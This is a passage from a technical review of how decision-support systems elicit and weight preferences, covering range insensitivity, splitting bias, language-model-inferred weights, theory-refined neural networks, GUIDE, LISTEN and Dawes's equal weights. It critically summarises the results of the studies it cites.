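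Flight 1: 0.667 × 0.9375 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.133 × 0 = 0.725

Flight 2: 0.667 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.133 × 1 = 0.700

Flight 1 wins again, by a margin still worth $30. A system that stores the rates ($30 for an hour, $160 for a nonstop flight) can't make this mistake, because the rates don't depend on where the scale ends. Neither approach shows what she thinks of fares above $600, because she hasn't been asked about them. If paying $1,000 would mean missing the rent, a straight line is wrong for that part of the scale.

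### How far people adjust for the range

A system could instead ask for new weights whenever the range changes. That works only if people take the range into account, and most experiments suggest that they do so too little. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and found that weights changed less than the theory requires. This happened both when people gave ratios directly and when a regression estimated the weights, although the regression came closer. They measured the adjustment with an index that is 0 if the weights don't change and 1 if they change as much as they should. Monat gives their results as 0.17 to 0.75, with an average of 0.34.

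The size of the error depends on which question people are asked. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods in two experiments. Monat reports that, on the same index, direct ratings of importance scored 0.12, swing weights 0.62, and trade-off questions between 0.63 and 0.78. Fischer's explanation is that people take more account of the range when a question makes them compare specific changes in different attributes.

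An experiment in *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* supports this explanation. It tested a bottom-up version of AHP, which should make people more aware of the differences between the options before they weigh the attributes. AHP and direct ratio weights were still significantly less sensitive to the range than swing and trade-off weights.

Even the better methods can leave the recommendation wrong. In the flight example, the weight on cost has to double relative to the other two weights, and Flight 2 wrongly stays ahead until about three-quarters of that increase has been made. It is therefore safer for the program to calculate the new weights from the old ones than to rely on the traveller to adjust them in her head.

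Trade-off questions are also biased. Fischer found that they gave more weight to the most important attribute than the other two methods did, which anchoring would produce if people stopped adjusting that attribute too soon. Swing weighting may have the opposite bias. Sun and colleagues report that in an experiment by Rezaei (2021) in which the actual weights were known, swing weighting gave too little weight to the more important attributes and too much to the less important ones.

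### Do people have a range of their own in mind?

People might ignore the stated range because they already have a sensible one in mind. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had college students assign weights to the attributes of apartments and of sites for natural gas plants, and according to Monat the ranges made almost no difference to the weights. A student who knows what rents are like may not think rent matters more or less just because a few apartments on a list are unusually expensive.

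Experiments by Beattie and Baron (1991) fit this idea. Monat reports that the range had no effect on weights in five of them. It made a substantial difference in the sixth, where people judged leadership and interpersonal skills on arbitrary scales that they couldn't relate to anything they knew. But Goldstein (1990) found that graduate students adjusted their weights when the range of rents changed, even though rent is a familiar attribute.

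Monat proposes asking people for a price they would call excellent and one they would call terrible, scoring the options between those two, and using ordinary importance weights. Most analysts instead set the ends of each scale at the best and worst options available. Monat's example has three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, and a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7. If the price scale runs only from $15,900 to $16,100, the cheapest car, a Cavalier, wins by 7.0 to 3.0 over an Accord that is better on fuel economy, performance and style. (Monat prints the Accord's total as 0.3, but his figures add up to 3.0.) On a scale from $12,000 to $20,000, the prices score almost the same and the Accord wins.

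Monat tested the method on 42 graduate students and staff at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, using similar cars. When they used their own price ranges and importance weights, all of them ranked the Accord first, the Saturn second and the Cavalier third. When they used swing weights and scales set by the three cars, one person ranked another car above the Accord and six ranked the Cavalier above the Saturn. Monat counts those six rankings as errors, but the Cavalier cost $100 less, and someone could reasonably prefer saving $100 to getting one extra mile per gallon and one extra point for style. The same comparison for televisions is more convincing, because 23 percent chose a set that was $9 cheaper but slightly worse on sound and repairs.

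The method also relies on people's importance weights matching the ranges they name, and Monat's procedure doesn't ensure that. His participants chose their weights without being told to consider those ranges, and the prices they called terrible went from $22,000 to $60,000. If two people have the same weights and both call $18,000 excellent, a $1,000 price difference counts less than a third as much for the one who calls $60,000 terrible as for the one who calls $31,000 terrible. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than weights for other ranges. Monat replies that they never asked people for their own extremes.

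### Splitting an attribute

How a developer divides the attributes can also change the weights. Suppose the traveller gives 50 points to cost, 30 to travel time and 20 to the layover, and the developer then splits travel time into hours in the air and hours on the ground. The two parts should share the 30 points. If they get more than 30 between them, decision analysts call this splitting bias. *Behavioral influences on weight judgments in multiattribute decision making* (Weber and Borcherding, 1993) reviews it along with range insensitivity.

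If both flights score the same on each part as they did on total time, Flight 2 overtakes Flight 1 once the two parts together get more than 45 points. The traveller might easily give each part 25, since neither weight looks excessive alone. An analyst can check for this by asking her to compare the fare with the whole journey time, and then with each part separately. If the weights for the parts don't add up to the weight for the whole, she needs to reconsider them.

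### Weights inferred from language models' choices

A language model can supply weights without anyone asking the traveller, either by stating them or by making choices from which a researcher can estimate them. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* took the second approach in February 2026. It gave three models 240 choices between two hotel rooms in Hong Kong, at prices from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night, and told them to decide for a user. It then fitted a formula to each model's choices and divided each feature's coefficient by the price coefficient to get the extra amount the model was in effect willing to pay for that feature. It compared these amounts with estimates for human guests from a 2015 study by Masiero, Heo and Pan.

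| Extra per night, in HK$ | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |

Gemini, the newest of the three, came closest to the human figures on most features, but it still valued club access almost twice as much as the guests did and the view about a third as much. The researchers use the human figures only as a reference, because what guests at one hotel valued in 2015 doesn't determine what anyone else should value.

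Some of the differences come from the wording. The prompt described the club as including breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. Removing this description reduced the value of club access by almost half on average for all three models. Adding a sentence about sunsets and famous people's boats nearly doubled the value of the view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. Part of this may be reasonable, since breakfast has value, but a hotel could exploit it by writing longer descriptions. Swapping the order of the rooms also changed the value of the view, reducing it from HK$511 to HK$193 for Llama and raising it from HK$116 to HK$365 for GPT-4o.

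Information about the user had much larger effects. After three examples of the user choosing the more expensive room, the value of club access rose to 6 to 10 times its original level. When the prompt described a student travelling as cheaply as possible, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, and the other two did so in more than 95 percent of cases. Few real students would refuse to pay even slightly more for a refundable booking.

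For a business traveller whose company was paying for everything, Gemini's value for club access came to HK$92,562 a night. Such a high figure makes some sense, because price should have almost no influence on the choice when the user pays nothing, and dividing by a price coefficient close to zero gives an enormous number. But when the researchers combined this description with the three expensive examples, Gemini's choices began to favour higher prices, which nothing in the prompt justified.

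The study didn't recover any real user's weights, because the researchers invented the students, business travellers and their past choices. It also left the range of prices unchanged, so it doesn't show whether language models adjust for ranges better than people do. This gap matters for systems like Jovine and colleagues', in which a language model proposes weights for attributes scaled from 0 to 1. If the model responds to "I mostly care about price" with a weight of 0.7 whatever the range of fares, it makes the same mistake as the program that stretched its cost scale.

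### Language models that carry out the AHP

In a September 2026 paper, Han and colleagues had language models carry out the whole AHP, including choosing the criteria, comparing them in pairs, calculating the weights and scoring the options. They tested this on legal questions, such as whether "Salt" is a generic name for packaged sodium chloride. Pairs of law students worked through some of the same questions by hand. The researchers discarded 12 of the 20 sets of student annotations because the criteria were invalid or inconsistent, leaving 60 questions.

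The effect on accuracy depended on the model. GPT-4o-mini answered 73.3 percent of the questions correctly without the AHP, 78.3 percent when prompted to follow it, and 81.7 percent when a coordinating program divided the steps among several agents. The largest gain was about five questions. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 68.3 to 53.3 percent with the AHP prompt. Results were also mixed when two models ranked ten universities and the researchers compared the rankings with published league tables. With the AHP, GPT-4o-mini's rank correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.42 on one table and fell from 0.69 to 0.60 on another.

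The students had calculated weights for their criteria, but Han and colleagues compared only the criteria and the final answers with those of the models. They used another language model to pick which of three prompting methods produced criteria closest to the students' list, so even the closest may not have been very close. The students' weights express how much each criterion counts towards a correct legal answer. They are not preferences like a traveller's weights, which depend on what she would give up.

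## Starting from assumed preferences and correcting them with data

A system has to assume something about a new traveller before she answers any questions. It may assume that she prefers lower fares, that she values an hour at $30, or that she resembles other people of her age. Wellman's URP kept each assumption until a user withdrew it, and the monotone networks described earlier can't drop theirs. Other designs start from assumptions that the person's answers can override. The system needs fewer answers if the assumptions are roughly right. When they are wrong, the result depends on which parts of the model the answers can change.

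### Dominance rules inside a neural network

Geisler, Ha and Haddawy (2001), in *Modeling User Preferences via Theory Refinement*, tried this idea on flights described by cost, travel time and layovers. They wrote their assumptions as three rules, one for each attribute. The rule for cost is:

if Flight A is cheaper than Flight B, takes no longer and has no more layovers, the traveller prefers Flight A

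The other two rules do the same for a shorter journey and for avoiding a layover. Each rule assumes that the traveller's preference is monotonic in its attribute, and none covers trade-offs, such as how much more the traveller would pay to save an hour.

The researchers then built the rules into a neural network with a technique called KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Network), which Jude Shavlik and Geoffrey Towell had introduced in 1989. A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. The strength of a connection is also called a weight, but it isn't a rate of exchange between attributes. Training usually starts from random strengths and adjusts them until the network's answers match the examples. In the flight network:

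- the input is the cost, travel time and layover of two flights
- a layer of comparison units works out which flight has the lower, equal or higher level of each attribute
- strong connections join these units to the next layer, so that a unit there switches on when all the conditions of a rule hold
- the output shows whether the traveller prefers the first flight

The network also has all the other possible connections between neighbouring layers, with small random strengths. Before training, it should therefore choose correctly when one flight dominates the other, but its answers are close to arbitrary when neither does. Training on the traveller's choices teaches it her trade-offs but can also weaken the connections that represent the rules. The comparison units can change too. If she ignores small differences in fare, the network can learn to treat $250 and $255 as equal.

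Geisler and colleagues tested the network on simulated travellers whose preferences followed weighted sums. After 30 comparisons between random pairs of flights, it predicted about 84 percent of new comparisons correctly. A network without the rules needed between 50 and 75 comparisons to reach the same accuracy.

Thirty comparisons can still mean looking at 60 flights. To reduce the work, the researchers had a simulated traveller sort flights into those she liked and those she disliked. If she likes seven flights and dislikes seven, the system can infer 49 comparisons, because she prefers each flight she likes to each one she dislikes. With these 14 flights, the network with the rules reached 89 percent accuracy and the network without them reached 72 percent. With 49 random comparisons, the network with the rules reached 94 percent, but those comparisons required almost a hundred flights.

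### When the rules are wrong for a person

The simulated travellers in those tests all obeyed the assumptions. To test travellers who don't, Geisler and colleagues needed to measure how badly the assumptions fit a person. They defined the distance between two rankings as the probability that they order a randomly chosen pair of outcomes differently. The degree of violation is the distance between the person's ranking and the closest ranking that obeys the assumptions.

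For example, take the four flights from the discussion of dominance, where Flight 1 dominates Flight 3 and Flight 2 dominates Flight 4. Suppose a traveller ranks them 3, 1, 2, 4, because Flight 3 lands after her hotel opens. The closest ranking that satisfies the rules is 1, 3, 2, 4. The two rankings differ on one of the six pairs, so the degree of violation is 1/6, or about 0.17.

The researchers created preferences with different degrees of violation by shuffling randomly chosen outcomes in rankings that obeyed the rules.

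| Degree of violation | Accuracy after 30 comparisons | Accuracy after 50 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 85% | 92% |
| 0.36 | 76% | 78% |
| 0.5 | about the same as without the rules | about the same as without the rules |

At a violation of 0.19, a ranking that obeys the assumptions can get at most 81 percent of pairs right, but the network reached 92 percent. At 0.36, the limit is 64 percent, and the network reached 78 percent. Training must therefore have overridden some of the assumptions, not just filled in the trade-offs they left open. At 0.5, the assumptions no longer helped, but they did little harm.

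These limits are approximate. The researchers looked for the closest ranking by trying about 2,000 weighted sums with random weights. This measure can overstate how far a person violates the three rules. The second traveller, for example, values an hour more on a nonstop flight, and she obeys all three rules although no weighted sum fits her. Random shuffling also produces exceptions without any pattern, so the test doesn't show how quickly the network would learn a real traveller's exceptions, which usually have a reason, such as wanting a longer flight if it is overnight.

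Because training can override the initial assumptions, a few unusual comparisons could lead the network to rank the more expensive of two otherwise identical flights higher. The network also compares flights in pairs instead of scoring each one, so it could rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

### A test on patients' answers

*Eliciting Utilities by Refining Theories of Monotonicity and Risk* (Restificar, Haddawy and colleagues, 2002) applied the method to choices that involve risk. The data came from a 1988 study by Miyamoto and Eraker, in which 27 hospital patients with cancer, heart disease, diabetes and other serious illnesses each answered 24 questions. A typical question was how many years in a given state of health would be worth as much as an even chance of, say, two or ten years in that state.

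The network started with rules for the obvious cases. A patient takes the gamble if neither result is worse than the sure number of years and at least one is better, and refuses it if neither result is better and at least one is worse. A second version added rules about attitude to risk, based on where the patient's answer falls between the two results:

(answer − worse result) / (better result − worse result)

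A patient who says that an even chance of living two or ten years is worth five years for certain has a fraction of (5 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 0.375. A fraction of 0.5 would mean the patient is risk-neutral, and a higher one would mean the patient is risk-seeking. Given a range for this fraction, the rules predict that the patient will choose a certain number of years over the gamble if that number falls above the range, and will choose the gamble if it falls below.

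The researchers trained networks on between one and 23 of a patient's answers and tested them on the rest. The network with the simple rules was more accurate than one without rules, and the difference was significant at the 90 percent level for 22 of the 23 training sizes. The gap was widest when there were few training answers.

The version with rules about risk scored higher still, but the comparison isn't fair. That score covers only patients whose answers showed a fairly consistent liking for risk, while the other results cover all 27. The risk-seeking patients may have been easier to predict. The system also can't choose the right risk rules in advance for a new patient, whose attitude to risk is still unknown.

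Haddawy, Ha and colleagues (2003) present the flight and medical studies together in *Preference Elicitation via Theory Refinement* and conclude that even weak and somewhat inaccurate assumptions greatly reduce the data needed for an accurate model. The flight results support this for inaccurate assumptions, but the medical study didn't vary how wrong the rules were. Both trained networks are hard to interpret. Restificar and colleagues propose recovering a patient's utility function by putting the gamble questions to the network as if it were the patient.

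### A readable model with uncertain weights

In *GUIDE*, Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026) describe a system that talks with an investor through a language model and recommends an investment portfolio. GUIDE uses the investor's answers to correct its assumptions, but keeps its preference model readable. The language model words the questions and interprets free-text replies, while a separate program stores what GUIDE has inferred about the investor.

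The program scores each portfolio on several dimensions, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds the results. Each dimension is an average of recorded features, some with negative coefficients. For instance, "risk tolerance" has coefficients of −1 for risk level, −0.9 for volatility, −0.6 for the share of stocks, 0.6 for the share of bonds and similar investments, and 0.3 for ease of withdrawal. The name is misleading because a high weight on this dimension favours safe portfolios, so a developer who relied on the name could easily reverse the preference.

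GUIDE doesn't settle on one set of weights. It keeps 200 guesses, each with a probability, and every answer raises the probability of the guesses that fit it. Suppose there are only two guesses about an investor, an 80 percent chance that she is cautious and a 20 percent chance that she is bold. GUIDE asks her to choose between a safe fund and a risky one. If she is cautious, the safe fund's utility is 0.5 higher for her, and if she is bold, the risky fund's is 0.5 higher. GUIDE allows for mistakes and inconsistent answers. By its formula, someone chooses the fund that is better by 0.5 with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. If she chooses the risky fund, the probability that she is cautious becomes:

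(0.8 × 0.27) / (0.8 × 0.27 + 0.2 × 0.73) = 0.60

A second choice like this reduces it to 0.35, so two answers are enough to reverse the starting assumption.

To decide what to ask, GUIDE estimates how much each possible question would reduce its uncertainty about the ranking of the portfolios. It measures this uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 if all the guesses give the same ranking and 1 bit if they are split evenly between two rankings. For an investor who is equally likely to be cautious or bold, the question about the two funds would reduce the entropy from 1 bit to 0.84. A question that cautious and bold investors would answer the same way wouldn't reduce it at all. GUIDE can compare very different questions on this scale, including choices between portfolios and questions about rules or about which dimension matters more.

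Rules cover preferences that weights express badly. A hard rule, such as "nothing above 40% risk", removes every portfolio that breaks it. A soft rule lowers the probability of guesses that conflict with it, by an amount that depends on GUIDE's confidence in the rule and the size of the conflict. If an investor repeatedly chooses portfolios that break one of her hard rules, GUIDE makes the rule soft. This protects her from a limit she stated carelessly or the language model misunderstood.

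### Assumptions from a population

GUIDE also starts with assumptions about groups of people, drawn from a national survey of American investors. A program compares each group's average on a trait with the overall average. It proposes a rule if the two differ by at least 10 points on a 0-to-100 scale and the group includes at least 5 percent of respondents. In Tiwari and colleagues' example, investors aged 55 or over score 12 points below average on how far ahead they plan, and 80 percent of them are below the average. The program proposes that older investors have shorter time horizons, with a confidence of 0.8.

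A developer must review each of these rules before the system uses it in a live conversation. The developer sees the rule as an English sentence and can accept it, drop it, or change its threshold, confidence or strength. The system can also show which approved rules conflict with each other. This review can catch a rule that makes no sense, such as one that arose from a badly chosen survey question, but it can't identify the 20 percent of older investors who plan further ahead than average. The system can correct its assumption about those investors only by using their answers.

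### How GUIDE performed

Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five simulated investors, including a young one seeking growth, a cautious retiree and one who cared about sustainability. Another language model answered the questions as the investor. After each turn, the system recommended one of 75 portfolios, and the researchers calculated the investor's regret compared with her best portfolio.

The simulations compared GUIDE with two earlier methods. OPEN (2024) asks people to choose between options described by features that a language model has made up. PEBOL (2024) asks yes-or-no questions and updates a score for each portfolio directly. The table gives each investor's average regret over 50 simulations. It also includes a version of GUIDE that, after finding the relevant dimensions, could ask only for choices between portfolios.

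| Turn | OPEN | PEBOL | GUIDE with choices only | Full GUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.678 | 0.651 | 0.279 | 0.278 |
| 5 | 0.560 | 0.461 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.457 | 0.392 | 0.026 | 0.071 |
| 15 | 0.455 | 0.348 | 0.027 | 0.081 |

GUIDE was far ahead from the first turn, but its regret more than doubled between turns 5 and 15. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to competition between kinds of question. Late in the conversation, a kind of question that GUIDE hasn't asked recently can look informative, and the answer shifts weights that were already close to correct. The choices-only version didn't have this problem. The experiment ran all 15 turns, but in ordinary use GUIDE would stop once its ranking had settled, which should avoid much of the increase in regret.

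GUIDE's lead over the earlier methods may not be entirely due to its design, because it used Claude Opus 4.7 for its language tasks, while OPEN and PEBOL used GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model. The researchers also compared GUIDE with language models that simply asked questions and recommended a portfolio. GUIDE reached its lowest regret sooner for two of the five investors. For the other three, the researchers describe its performance only as competitive.

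The results also give little evidence that the population data helps. Regret was 0.442 for a version with neither population data nor a search for relevant dimensions, and 0.444 when only the population data was added. It fell to 0.279 only when GUIDE could also search for new dimensions during the conversation. None of the versions tested had the search without the population data, so the search alone may have produced the whole improvement.

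Every simulated investor's true utility was a weighted sum of portfolio features, the form GUIDE assumes. The test therefore shows how quickly GUIDE finds the weights when its formula is right, but not what it does when the formula is wrong. The second traveller, for example, would pay $40 to save an hour on a nonstop flight but only $10 on a flight with a layover. A system that learns a single value of time from her choices might settle near $25. More answers would narrow its estimate around that figure, even though it is wrong for every flight. Geisler and colleagues' simpler experiment did test preferences that broke the assumptions, but GUIDE has had no equivalent test.

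### Letting people edit what the system infers

Choices alone are often ambiguous, because options differ in many ways at once. If someone chooses one film over another, a system can't tell whether the reason was the humour, the director or the length. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes a method that puts its inferences into words so that people can correct them.

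The method uses a language model to compare pairs of options, such as films. The model lists reasons someone might choose each film and condenses them into a few named dimensions, such as emotional depth or action intensity. It also labels which film in a pair ranks higher on each dimension. From these labels, the method learns to calculate each dimension from a film's embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the film's description. It can then use a person's choices to estimate ten weights, one per dimension, instead of 4,096.

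The researchers ran two preregistered experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 choosing films. Everyone made 20 choices. For the group that only made choices, the researchers compared predictions based on the ten named dimensions with predictions based on ten random ones. The other two groups also saw three inferences after each choice. One of these groups could keep or remove each inference, and the other could move it to a different level on a five-step scale, which for films ran from "skip" to "love". For both, the researchers compared predictions with and without the edits.

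| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding edits that kept or removed inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding edits that changed the level | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Most of the benefit came from having sensible dimensions, and three of the four kinds of edit added a little more. The fourth, keeping or removing inferences about films, led to a small drop that could easily be chance. Yet the people who made these edits clearly preferred the summary of their tastes that included them. A person's approval of a preference model is therefore not enough to show that it predicts her choices any better.

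Edits helped most when the system had only a few choices to learn from, and the advantage faded as it got more. For the dilemmas, predictions were nearly always most accurate when the edits had at most half the strength they had during the experiment. The researchers chose the strengths behind the table's accuracy figures afterwards, testing each choice on people whose data hadn't influenced it.

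The ten dimensions leave out most of the ways in which the options differ. They capture 15.1 percent of the variance between dilemmas and 14.6 percent of the variance between films. Fifteen dimensions capture 17.2 percent for wines and 6.2 percent for language models' responses. These figures measure differences between the options' embeddings, not between people's choices, and much of that variation may not matter to anyone. According to Wojtowicz and colleagues' figures, even the ten dimensions that capture the most variance would capture only about 26 percent for dilemmas and 31 percent for films. Those dimensions predicted choices no better than the named ones did.

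A preference can still fall outside the ten dimensions. If someone chooses films for a favourite actor and no dimension reflects that, the system will attribute her choices to something else, such as action intensity. She can reject that inference, but she can't add the actor on the editing screen.

### When a weighted sum suits the stated priorities

A written request can contain information that no set of weights can represent. One version of LISTEN, a system by Jovine and colleagues, uses a language model to turn a person's written priorities into weights. The model then reads the full description of the highest-scoring option and revises the weights if that option seems wrong, repeating this up to a fixed number of rounds. The person answers no further questions, so the corrections depend on the language model's reading of the original request.

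Jovine and colleagues proposed concordance, a measure of how well a weighted sum suits a task. For each of four tasks, a person with experience of it wrote down their priorities and ranked the options they considered most relevant. The researchers then generated 10,000 weighted sums with random weights between −1 and 1. Concordance is the share of these sums whose highest-scoring option was on that person's list. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the chance that an option picked at random would be on the list.

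| Task | Options | Options on the expert's list | Concordance | Chance for a blind pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University exam schedules | 4,938 | 11 | 0.0015 | 0.0022 |
| Flights, Chicago to New York | 903 | 16 | 0.0025 | 0.018 |
| Headphones | 77 | 15 | 0.055 | 0.195 |
| Flights, Ithaca to Reston | 216 | 12 | 0.336 | 0.056 |

To test the measure, the researchers removed the strict budget and required features from the headphone buyer's priorities. Concordance rose from 0.055 to 0.244, and the version of LISTEN that uses weights chose significantly better headphones. In a second version, the language model picks the best option from each of several random batches and then chooses among the winners, without using weights. It did about as well with the strict requirements as without them. The result suggests that a system should apply fixed requirements as hard rules before it adds up scores,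 as GUIDE does.

Concordance is less informative for comparing different tasks. For the exam schedules, the headphones and the flights from Chicago to New York, a weighted sum with random weights did no better than a random pick at finding an option on the expert's list. This is probably because many random weights favour the wrong things, such as a higher price for headphones. Sensible weights might therefore still work on a task with low concordance. The measure also requires the expert's own ranking, so a system can't use it to check a new user's request before making a recommendation.

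The written priorities may leave a lot unspecified in any case. Jovine and colleagues gave them to other people and asked which options fitted them best. Many of these people chose as their top option one that wasn't on the expert's list. There were only four such attempts, but they suggest that even a careful reader can't recover someone's preferences from a paragraph.

### Starting assumptions from a language model

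Agentic-Priors, described earlier, takes starting weights from a language model and revises them as the user makes choices. It needs no data on earlier customers. Arcanjo and colleagues tested it on seven datasets of real people's answers and trips, covering transport, cars, beer and credit cards.

Before seeing any of a person's choices, the system predicted them 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than one that started with no assumptions about preferences. The largest difference, for trips in London, overstates the benefit of those assumptions, because the system without them was right only 21.6 percent of the time, while random guessing would have scored 25 percent. On three of the datasets, the two systems were equally accurate after a single observed choice.

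The researchers also compared the language model's assumptions with data from actual surveys, using log-loss, a measure that penalises confident wrong predictions. The assumptions did about as well as a survey of between 6 and 40 people, so a company that can question 50 customers should prefer their answers to the model's assumptions.

Most of the value came from general knowledge of the task. Giving the language model information about the individual user, such as whether they had a driving licence, raised accuracy from 46.8 to 61.9 percent for London trips. For American car buyers, information about the user made the starting assumptions worse, reducing accuracy from 56.5 to 52.3 percent.

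The language model also greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. Arcanjo and colleagues prompted it for a plausible range for each estimate, but had to widen the ranges about 16-fold before the system learned from choices at a normal speed. In the end they ignored the model's ranges and gave every weight the same wide range.

With the assumptions, the system predicted 43.6 percent of Chinese car buyers' choices correctly, compared with 36.3 percent without them, but its log-loss was worse (1.150 against 1.100). Assigning an equal chance to each of the three cars in a question would give a log-loss of 1.099. The assumptions often led to the right prediction but made the system too confident when they were wrong.

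### Which errors the answers can correct

In each design, a person's answers can change some parts of the model and leave others fixed.

| Design | What the answers can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based network | directions, trade-offs and interactions between attributes | the list of attributes |
| GUIDE | weights, rules, and how recorded features combine into dimensions | the recorded features and the weighted sum |
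| From Weights to Words | weights on the named dimensions | the dimensions and the weighted sum |
| LISTEN with weights | nothing after the written request, though the language model revises the weights | the scored attributes and the weighted sum |
| Agentic-Priors | weights, including their direction | the list of attributes and the weighted sum |

The knowledge-based network can correct the assumed preferences the most, but it has been tested on only three attributes at a time, and its user can't see what it has changed. The weighted-sum designs are easier to inspect and learn from fewer answers, but they can't represent the second traveller's preferences, however many questions she answers.

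None of the designs can learn about an attribute that its data doesn't contain. Suppose a traveller avoids the airline with the cheapest flights because it once lost her bags, and the system doesn't record airlines. Her choices will look as though she doesn't mind paying more, so a system that can override its assumptions may conclude that she prefers high fares, and each further choice will seem to confirm it. Keeping the original assumption about fares would have been better here, even though it contradicts her choices.

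Letting a user explain in her own words helps only if the system can use the explanation. GUIDE's language model can propose new dimensions during a conversation, but GUIDE rejects any that it can't calculate from recorded features. It logs the rejected proposals, so a developer could add the missing features for later users.

With enough data, a system can correct a strong assumption about an unusual person, unless it gave that assumption a probability of 100 percent. A short conversation may not provide enough data. In the example of the two funds, two risky choices reversed an 80 percent belief that the investor was cautious. Reversing a 99 percent belief would take five, and by then the investor may have accepted a recommendation or given up.

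Assumptions also affect which questions the system asks. GUIDE asks less about dimensions whose weights it treats as settled, and it avoids asking about limits it rates as unlikely. This saves time with most investors. But if an investor can't risk losing more than a tenth of her savings, and GUIDE has inferred from earlier answers that she has no such limit, it may not ask, and she will have to bring it up herself.

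## When the model is used outside the cases it fits

A formula can describe someone's preferences badly and still recommend good options. How often that happens depends on which options it compares and on whether a person reviews the result before anyone acts on it.

### Why rough formulas often work

The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the best-known case for crude weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He looked at predictions of a measurable result, such as a student's grades, from several scores. He put the scores on a common scale, oriented them so that higher scores predicted higher results, and tried different weights. The table gives the correlation between the predictions and the results.

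| Prediction | Average judge | Random weights (average) | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, by clinical psychologists | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| The same grades, by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings, by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
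| Values of ellipses, by people in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the average judge every time, and they can also beat weights estimated from data. For the faculty ratings, estimated weights reached a correlation of only 0.38 when Dawes tested them on new students. He says such weights need 15 or 20 observations per score before they do better than equal ones.

The ellipses matter most here because their true values didn't come from a sum. Yntema and Torgerson gave each ellipse the value ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stood for its size, eccentricity and greyness. No attribute adds anything by itself, yet an equal-weight sum of the three correlated 0.97 with the true values. The sum works because raising an attribute never lowers the value. If i, j and k vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation works out at 0.96.

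According to Dawes, equal weighting requires monotonicity and scores that aren't negatively correlated with each other. His evidence is about predicting facts, so it doesn't show that a traveller should give fare and travel time equal weight. A high correlation across all the options also doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked option is the right one.

### How often a sum finds the best option

Durbach (2003), in *The treatment of uncertainty in multicriteria decision making*, directly tested the choice of the top option. Each simulated decision had 15 options, seven attributes and 50 possible futures. The simulated person's true utility followed the multiplicative formula with a positive k, so good levels of different attributes reinforced each other. An additive model then ranked the options using the correct weights, probabilities and single-attribute functions, omitting only the interactions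 between attributes.

The additive model ranked the truly best option first in 75 percent of the simulations and first or second in 90 percent. It ranked that option first 85 percent of the time when interactions were weakest (k = 1) and 65 percent when they were strongest (k = 8). Durbach arranged the options so that none dominated another in the most typical future, because dominated options would have made the task too easy.

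Much of this success comes from the arithmetic. With seven attributes of about equal weight and k = 3, each factor in the multiplicative formula ranges only from 1 to about 1.43. A logarithm is nearly straight over that range, so when outcomes are certain, the product ranks options almost exactly as a sum does. The result is less informative about someone like the second traveller, whose preferences don't fit the multiplicative formula.

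Other mistakes affected the rankings more. In simulations that included several kinds of error, leaving out one of the seven attributes (usually one of the less important) moved the best option from an average position of 2.2 to 3.7, and leaving out two moved it to 4.8. A random ranking would put it at 8 on average. Mixing 30 percent of one attribute into another, so that the recorded attributes violated the independence conditions, had a smaller effect, moving the best option from 3.3 to 3.9. In a separate experiment with errors of up to 0.1 in weights that averaged 0.14, the chance that the best option ranked in the top two fell to 60 percent.

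These figures are positions in a ranking, not utilities, so they don't show how much the person loses. The second-best option could be almost as good as the best or much worse.

Durbach built on simulations by Theodor Stewart. *Robustness of additive value function methods in MCDM* (Stewart, 1996) simulated true preferences that were additive over an ideal list of attributes, and a model that used an imperfect list. The model's sums identified the true ranking well if the errors were moderate and the model captured how the value of an improvement changes along each scale. Stewart (1993) had also concluded that a model needs curved value functions.

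Durbach found that replacing each curve with a single straight line did little harm, but he tested only one shape of curve, which was close to a straight line. He points out that Stewart tried four shapes and found that single lines could give extremely poor results. A developer who hasn't asked about the shape can't tell which result applies.

### Options that trade one attribute for another

The choice of weights matters little when options that are good in one way tend to be good in others. Suppose one person counts the second of two attributes double, and another counts the first double. If r is the correlation between the attributes on a common scale, the correlation between the two people's totals is:

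(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

With unrelated attributes, this gives 0.80, which is Dawes's own example of how little weights matter. The result falls to 0.50 when r is −0.5 and to zero when r is −0.8, where one person's ranking doesn't help predict the other's.

Attributes are often negatively correlated across the options that decision-support systems rank. Once a system discards dominated flights, any flight that is faster than another must be worse in some other way. The weights therefore matter more than they did on the full list.

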